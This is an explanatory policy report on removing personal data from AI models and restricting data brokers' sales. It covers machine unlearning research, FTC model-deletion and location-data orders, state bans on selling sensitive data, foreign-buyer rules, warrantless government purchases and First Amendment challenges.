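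Personal data is harder to delete from large language models because they can memorise rare details, such as the contact information that GPT-2 reproduced. The only certain way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without that record, which costs millions of dollars for a large model. Researchers are looking for cheaper methods, a field called machine unlearning.

Developers can prepare for deletion before training a model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. With 20 parts, a deletion requires redoing a twentieth of the training. In their tests, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records.

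Deletion requests that arrive in batches reduce the advantage. If 100 people scattered at random through the data ask for deletion, the chance that a given part contains none of them is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the developer will almost certainly have to redo nearly every part. The researchers also saved checkpoints during training, which avoids some of the retraining by letting a developer resume from the point before a deleted record came in, but DROP produces a new batch of requests every 45 days. Separate small models also tend to be less accurate than one model trained on everything, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

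The alternative is to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, for example by briefly training it to be less likely to produce the text to be removed. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues taught a model invented facts about 200 fictional authors, tried to remove the facts about some of them, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those facts. None of the standard methods they tried worked well. Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods the same year. Most stopped a model from repeating the text word for word but damaged its other abilities. The damage grew when the researchers made several removals in succession, as a developer who processes deletions every 45 days would have to.

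The information may also still be in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues took models that had apparently forgotten certain texts and stored their weights with less precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With some unlearning methods, the models showed about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this step and 83% afterwards. These experiments are two years old and newer methods may do better, but a regulator would need a reliable test before accepting unlearning as deletion.

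A developer can more easily block the output, by adding a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out a certain person's phone number. The filter is quick to add and prevents most of the harm, but the number remains in the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

Privacy law is also slowly beginning to cover AI models. Since 2025, California's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems that can output it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that an authority could order a company to erase a model developed unlawfully. Neither the California law nor the board's opinion specifies how a developer should remove one person's data from a model with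 billions of weights.

In the United States, the FTC has already ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. It imposed a similar requirement on the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over data from children, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops. It also ordered the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products it had made from them.

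Such orders make unlawful collection less profitable because the company loses the models it built as well as the data it collected. They are poorly suited to helping a single person, though, because an agency must bring the case and the order destroys a whole model over part of its data. They would be hardest to apply to a company several sales away from the broker, which may not know which of its models used the unlawfully collected records.

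## Limits on sale and resale

Deleting a broker's data often doesn't remove copies the broker has already sold, because buyers may keep them. Some governments have therefore begun to forbid certain sales. A law can ban the sale of a type of data, ban sales to a type of buyer, or allow sales only for certain purposes. Bans on types of data are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see from the file itself whether it contains, for example, medical diagnoses. To enforce a ban on a type of buyer, the inspector also needs the seller's records. Limits on purpose are the hardest to enforce, because the buyer chooses how to use the data after the sale.

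### Bans on selling sensitive data

In 2024 Maryland became the first state to ban the sale of sensitive data in a general privacy law, which took effect in October 2025. The ban covers data that reveal a person's race, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation, transgender or non-binary status, national origin or immigration status. It also covers genetic and biometric data, children's data and precise locations. The ban applies even if the person consents (Bloomberg Law, *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance*, 2025), so a broker cannot defend a sale by citing permission the person gave to an app.

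The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026), in force since July, extended the ban to inferences, so a broker that guesses someone's religion from their shopping can no longer argue that it never collected that information. The act also defines a precise location as one that places a person, phone or vehicle within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). Including vehicles brings in companies that sell records from number-plate cameras.

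| State | Year passed | Data that companies may not sell |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 2024 | All sensitive data |
| Oregon | 2025 | Precise locations, and any personal data of people under 16 |
| Virginia | 2026 | Precise locations |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Precise locations |
| New Jersey | 2026 | All sensitive data |

Massachusetts was considering a similar ban in July 2026, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bans the Sale of Sensitive Data, Creates Data Broker Registry* (2026).

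New Jersey has the heaviest penalty. A broker, or a company that sells its own customers' data to brokers, owes $50,000 for each sensitive record it sells, licenses or offers for sale. The penalty for selling a list of 200 people with diabetes could therefore be $10 million. Maryland's maximum is $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for a repeated one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce Maryland's law.

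The two states also differ on small companies. New Jersey's ban has no minimum size. Hunton's *Maryland Legislature Passes State Privacy Bill with Robust Requirements* explains that Maryland's law applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, or of 10,000 if data sales bring in more than a fifth of their revenue. A broker with files on 9,000 Marylanders is therefore exempt from the ban.

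New Jersey is not yet enforcing its ban, and a bill to repair it would let political campaigns and certain non-profits buy sensitive data for elections or research. According to Biryukov, Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told senators that the bill would also open a loophole, because it forbids only sales from one business to another. A broker could sell the diabetes list to an individual or a non-profit, who could then lawfully sell it to an insurer. The current law rules this out by forbidding the first sale.

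### The FTC's orders against location brokers

The Federal Trade Commission has imposed narrower bans on individual companies, using its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. Francis counts five cases that the agency announced against location data companies between 2022 and 2024. The four cases below include the largest of these brokers.

| Company | Settlement | What the FTC alleged |
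|---|---|---|
| X-Mode Social | January 2024 | It sold raw location data without removing visits to sensitive places, and made a list of people who had visited certain medical offices in Ohio |
| Gravy Analytics | December 2024 | It used locations that it knew people had not agreed to share, and listed people who had attended churches and breast cancer events |
| Mobilewalla | December 2024 | It kept data from advertising auctions that it had lost, and inferred traits such as race from people's movements |
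| Kochava | May 2026 | It sold precise locations linked to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers |

Only Kochava fought its case in court for long. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint because it gave too few facts, and the agency filed a fuller one in June 2023. According to Privacy SOS, it described how FTC analysts used a free sample of Kochava's data to follow someone from an abortion clinic to their home.

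In February 2024 the judge let the new complaint go ahead. He held that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury under the FTC's law, and that the agency had to show only that harm was likely. This makes such cases much easier to bring, because stalking victims rarely know which broker's data the stalker used to find them.

All these settlements forbid the company to sell location data associated with a list of sensitive places. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) shows how this works for Kochava and its data-selling subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions. The subsidiary must:

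- draw up a list of sensitive places, such as clinics, places of worship, schools and shelters, and review it every three months
- check within 30 days of a new supply agreement, and every year after that, that people consented to the collection and sale of their locations
- stop using any locations for which it cannot confirm consent
- tell people who ask which companies it has sold precise location data to

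Kochava must meet most of the same conditions before it sells location data itself. Both companies must also send the order to customers who received precise locations in the previous two years. They must report to the FTC if they find that a customer has shared locations in breach of its contract. The companies have to name only their own customers as recipients, so a person would not learn about anyone who bought the data from those customers.

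Kochava got easier terms than the earlier companies. Its list of sensitive locations omits several places on Mobilewalla's, including prisons, union offices, protests and gay bars. Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, written by three former federal officials, also criticises the order for banning the sale of sensitive locations but not their use. A company banned only from selling them could still use a visit to a clinic to decide which advertisements a person sees. The X-Mode order banned both sale and use. But this gap is probably smaller than the former officials suggest, because the Kochava order also requires the company to delete or make non-sensitive any sensitive locations for which it cannot confirm consent.

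Removing sensitive places from a person's location data may still leave enough to reveal visits to them. For example, if a phone leaves home at 9:00, reaches the car park beside a clinic at 9:25, disappears, and reappears there at 10:40, a buyer can guess that its owner was at the clinic. If a clinic and a shop share a building, the Kochava order allows the company to link the phone to the shop. The state bans avoid both problems because they cover every precise location, sensitive or not.

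The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The orders against X-Mode, Gravy and Mobilewalla therefore imposed no fines, and their main deterrent is the risk of penalties for violating them.

### Limits on foreign buyers

Two federal measures restrict sales to certain buyers rather than all data sales. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA), passed in April 2024, applies to brokers. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, applies to any American person or company.

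| | PADFAA | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden buyers | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and entities they control | The same countries, Cuba, Venezuela, and people or companies closely tied to any of them |
| Minimum amount of data | One person's | Depends on the type |
| Anonymised data | Allowed if nobody can reasonably link them to a person or device | Forbidden |
| Sales to buyers in other countries | No special rule | The contract must forbid resale to the listed countries |

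PADFAA has the longer list of sensitive data. Its sixteen categories include private messages, passwords, calendars, military status and a person's activity across websites over time, which probably covers much of the data used in online advertising. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. It warned 13 brokers in February 2026 but had brought no formal case by July. The law firm Morrison Foerster takes the warnings as a sign that enforcement is a priority.

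The FTC could start with the 33 brokers that told California they had supplied data to parties in the four countries, although that data may not have been sensitive.

The Justice Department's rule applies only above a minimum number of people, which depends on the type of data: more than 100 for genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints or precise locations, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers. Sales to the same buyer over 12 months count together. A broker that sold the locations of 300 different phones each month to one Chinese company would cross the limit in the fourth month. If four companies bought 300 each, every sale would look lawful unless an investigator discovered that the four were working together.

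The rule also covers resale. An American company that sells bulk sensitive data to a Dutch company, for example, must make it promise not to resell the data to a listed country or anyone closely tied to one. The American company must report any known or suspected breach of that promise. But the rule does not require the Dutch company to get the same promise from its own customers. It could sell the data to a company in Singapore, which could sell them to a buyer in China without breaking any contract. American sellers can write a stricter contract that requires every later buyer to make the same promise, though they may never find out whether those buyers did.

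### Checks on the buyer's purpose

From January 2027, Vermont will require data brokers to check their buyers. A buyer must identify itself, state its purpose and certify that it will not use the data for anything else. The broker must verify the buyer's identity, review the purpose, and refuse the sale if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer will break the law or use the data for another purpose. Vermont already bans acquiring brokered data for stalking, fraud or unlawful discrimination, but brokers have had no duty to look for signs of these uses.

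The new duty closely resembles one in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which has applied to sellers of credit reports for decades. In one well-known failure, ChoicePoint sold records to identity thieves who had posed as small businesses. In 2006 the FTC alleged that ChoicePoint had approved applicants despite obvious warning signs, such as the use of commercial mail drops as business addresses. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million for consumers. The case suggests that regulators can use a duty to verify buyers to catch careless sellers, but may learn about the carelessness only after the harm.

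A buyer that identifies itself truthfully can still lie about its purpose or change it later. For example, a marketing company could buy a list of older homeowners to sell them stairlifts, then use it to sell them dubious investments, and the broker would still have complied with Vermont's law.

Under the EU's GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people. Unlike a contract, this rule binds everyone who handles the data, including a buyer that never dealt with the original collector. A buyer must know the original purpose to judge compatibility, so it needs a provenance record to comply.

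### The withdrawn federal rule

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed applying the Fair Credit Reporting Act to many more brokers. Under the proposal, a company that sold information about people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, whatever its customers did with the information. The proposal also covered the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that credit bureaus sell separately from their credit reports. Brokers could then have sold such data only for purposes the Act permits, which generally exclude marketing.

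The proposal would also have helped with resale. Under the Act, a company that buys a consumer report to resell must tell the agency that supplied it who the final user is and what the report is for. The reseller must also take reasonable steps to ensure that its customers, and any further resellers, use the report only for a permitted purpose. These are among the few American rules that cover personal data beyond the first buyer.

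Industry groups opposed the plan. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and screening companies, argued that the CFPB lacked the evidence to justify the rule and that the rule would disrupt law enforcement and fraud prevention. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the proposal, which was meant to settle which data bring a broker under the Act. It said such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

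### Government purchases without a warrant

The American government is a large customer of data brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past phone locations from a phone company. Agencies have since bought similar information from brokers without a warrant, on the theory that a purchase on the open market is not a search. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reports that Venntel, a major supplier to federal agencies, has advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices.

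In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department's warrantless purchases of location data had broken privacy rules, and the department stopped them. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers have since asked the inspector general to investigate whether the purchases have resumed, citing a contract awarded without competition to the broker Penlink, according to Location Business News' *Lawmakers Demand Probe of DHS Warrantless Location Data Purchases*.

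The main federal proposal, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would ban agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not. A group of 17 state attorneys general has also asked Congress to require warrants and, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General, wants agencies to delete unlawfully collected information and any AI models related to it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to limit purchases of such data by its own police and other agencies.

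A state cannot easily tell federal agencies what to buy, so Maryland has restricted the sellers. The 2026 bill originally banned a sale if the seller knew or should have known that the buyer wanted the data for immigration enforcement (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). To prove a violation, the state would have had to show both the buyer's purpose and that the seller knew or should have known it. Maryland's courts warned of a similar difficulty with another part of the bill, saying they would need new procedures to determine why each person wanted a public record.

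The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to HB 711* replaced the test. The law now forbids a company to knowingly sell personal data to any government unit that, in the previous six months, has carried out civil immigration enforcement or supported it with staff or other resources. A seller can recognise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as such a unit without guessing its plans, but would have more trouble recognising a county police force that lent a few officers to an operation in March. A drawback of the clearer test is that it also blocks sales for purposes unrelated to immigration, such as a fraud investigation.

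In August 2026 We Are CASA, a group that supports immigrants and working-class people, and 11 other organisations complained to Maryland's attorney general. They accused Penlink of selling phone locations, and Motorola, Flock Safety, LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and others of selling car locations from plate-reading cameras, according to *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026). They alleged that some of the companies also broke the ban on sales to immigration agencies. Penlink and Thomson Reuters denied breaking the law, and Penlink asked the groups to withdraw the complaint against it. The attorney general's office declined to comment.

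Maryland could test part of the complaint without tracing any resale. Baltimore County's police have had a contract for Webloc, Penlink's location tool, so the attorney general could ask to see the results of searching a Baltimore street. Coordinates in Maryland would show that the tool covers the state, and where the phones spend most nights would suggest whether their owners live there. Thomson Reuters says its plate-reading product offers randomly collected images and cannot follow a car in real time. That may not be a defence, because Maryland's definition of a precise location does not mention real-time tracking.

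### Could a regulator detect a forbidden resale?

Suppose a broker sells phone locations to a traffic consultancy under a contract that forbids resale. The consultancy secretly sells them to a marketing company, which sells them to a debt collector. A regulator that finds the file at the debt collector will see device identifiers, coordinates and times. The collector names the marketing company, which says it bought data from several suppliers and kept no record of which rows came from whom. The same phones may appear in a dozen other brokers' files, so the regulator cannot prove that these rows passed through the consultancy.

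A ban on selling precise locations works much better here. The marketing company broke the law by selling the file to the collector, so the regulator no longer needs to know where the file came from. Without a record of its origin, the regulator still could not find the earlier sellers, but the last seller would be liable. Limits on who may buy the data and for what purpose lack this advantage, because the same file can be lawful for one company to hold but not for another.

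Contracts help only if someone checks that they are followed. Complementics had a promise from Gravy about where its data would go but probably could not tell whether Gravy had kept it. Kochava must report breaches by its customers within 30 days of determining that a breach has occurred, but a company that does not look for breaches will find few to report. A contract could also require each buyer to impose the same terms on the next one and to give the original seller the names of all later buyers. Companies that treat their customer lists as secret would resist this, and so might any buyer with a cheaper supplier.

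An auditor who compares a broker's sales records with its customers' purchase records will notice a sale that appears in only one set. But if the consultancy and the marketing company both leave out their sale, the comparison will not reveal it.

Planted test records, or decoys, can expose such a sale. Owners of mailing lists have long added invented names to the lists they rent out, to catch customers who use them more often than they paid for. A broker could give each customer its own set of decoys. If the consultancy's decoys turned up at the debt collector, the leak must have started with the consultancy. With 20 decoys per customer, a customer that resold a random tenth of the file would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of passing on at least one. If later companies filtered out half the decoys as suspicious, the chance would drop to about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Someone would still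 have to obtain the debt collector's copy to find the decoys.

Making the first seller liable for later resale would give it a reason to pay for such checks. In a hypothetical example, a $500 check reduces the chance of a forbidden resale from 10% to 2%, and the regulator catches one forbidden resale in 20. On average, the check saves the seller 0.4% of the penalty (0.08 × 0.05), so it pays for itself only if the penalty is above $125,000. A penalty of $50,000 per record would exceed that amount with three records. Maryland's $10,000 maximum for a first violation would exceed it only if the state counted at least 13 violations.

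But a careful seller could be punished for a customer's fraud, and a regulator would still have to prove that the data came from that seller. It may be easier to hold the last buyer responsible. In 2024 France's data protection authority fined Foriou €310,000 and Hubside.Store €525,000 for marketing calls based on data they had bought from brokers. Neither company had made sure that people had validly consented. The authority did not need to trace the data through every seller, because under the GDPR a company must be able to show that its own use of personal data is lawful. A rule like this puts the burden of a missing record on the buyer, which gives buyers a reason to prefer suppliers who keep records.

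### Fraud checks, traffic planning and small firms

The objection about fraud is strongest against a total ban. Requiring brokers to get consent from everyone in their files would also weaken banks' identity checks, because fraudsters would probably be the first to refuse. Most of the laws therefore contain exceptions. Maryland's privacy law does not prevent a company from detecting or investigating fraud, and New Jersey exempts data and institutions covered by the federal financial privacy law.

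Exceptions are risky because a file sold to detect fraud can contain the same details as one sold for marketing. The Kochava order excludes locations used to prevent fraud, or by federal agencies for national security, from its definition of "Precise Location Data". Kochava can therefore sell them despite the ban, and does not have to report it if the buyer passes them on in breach of contract. It must still check suppliers' consent, because that part of the order has no such exception. An exception would be safer if it barred the buyer from using the data for anything else.

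Francis warns that bans on selling locations could disrupt traffic analysis, emergency response and disaster relief. Planners mostly need totals, such as how many cars used a bridge between 8:00 and 9:00, and privacy laws generally allow the sale of totals that nobody can link to a person. But someone needs individual location trails to calculate those totals. If app makers cannot sell the trails to a company that adds them up, planners may be unable to buy the totals.

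One solution is for the company to process the trails for the app maker, with no right to keep or resell them. Many privacy laws do not count this as a sale, but New Jersey's broker law may. Brandmeyer points out that the law's definition of a sale lacks the usual exception for data that a company gives to its processors. Adding that exception would protect traffic planning and harm privacy much less than allowing sales of the trails themselves.

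Small firms have a stronger objection to buyer checks than to bans. A firm can comply with a ban on selling health data by not selling it, but verifying buyers takes time for each one. That may be a minor expense for a $50,000 licence and a prohibitive one for a $2 report. Brandmeyer also notes that companies selling data about New Jersey residents will have to find out whether each buyer counts as a broker. Exempting small firms would cut these costs, but a small broker can sell a dangerous file as easily as a large one, and a large broker could use an exempt firm as a supplier.

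### Free speech

American companies can also argue that selling data is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Their best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan their sales pitches. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers and others could still get them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it singled out marketing and drug companies for worse treatment.

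The Court did not rule out all state limits on the sale of data, and it suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had protected the records more consistently, allowing their sale or disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances. On this reasoning, Maryland's general ban on selling sensitive data looks safer than a ban on selling it to advertisers alone. Maryland's ban on sales to immigration agencies is easier to challenge because it depends on who the buyer is. Its defenders can answer that the state is limiting the government's access to data, whereas Vermont was trying to weaken a private company's sales pitch.

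Lower courts have since let several privacy laws stand, at least at an early stage. In 2020 a federal judge in Maine refused to strike down a law that makes internet providers get consent before they sell customers' data. In 2021 an Illinois judge rejected Clearview AI's free-speech defence and let a case proceed against the company, which had copied billions of photos from the web to build a face recognition service. In 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss lawsuits against brokers under Daniel's Law, which lets judges, police officers and their families demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and the brokers appealed. None of these cases tested a ban on selling all sensitive data.

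Daniel's Law is harder to defend in court than most broker laws because an address may already be in public records. Francis notes that laws restricting publicly available information are particularly at risk of free-speech challenges, and most of the state laws exempt such information. The exemption makes these laws easier to defend but lets people-search sites keep selling much of the information that helps stalkers.

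New Jersey's bill to amend the law could create a different problem by letting political campaigns buy data that other buyers cannot. In 2020 the Supreme Court considered a federal ban on automated calls to mobile phones that exempted calls to collect government debts. It held that the exemption unlawfully favoured one kind of speech, so it removed the exemption and kept the ban. If a court treated New Jersey's law the same way, the ban on sales would survive and campaigns could again lose access to the sensitive details in their voter files.
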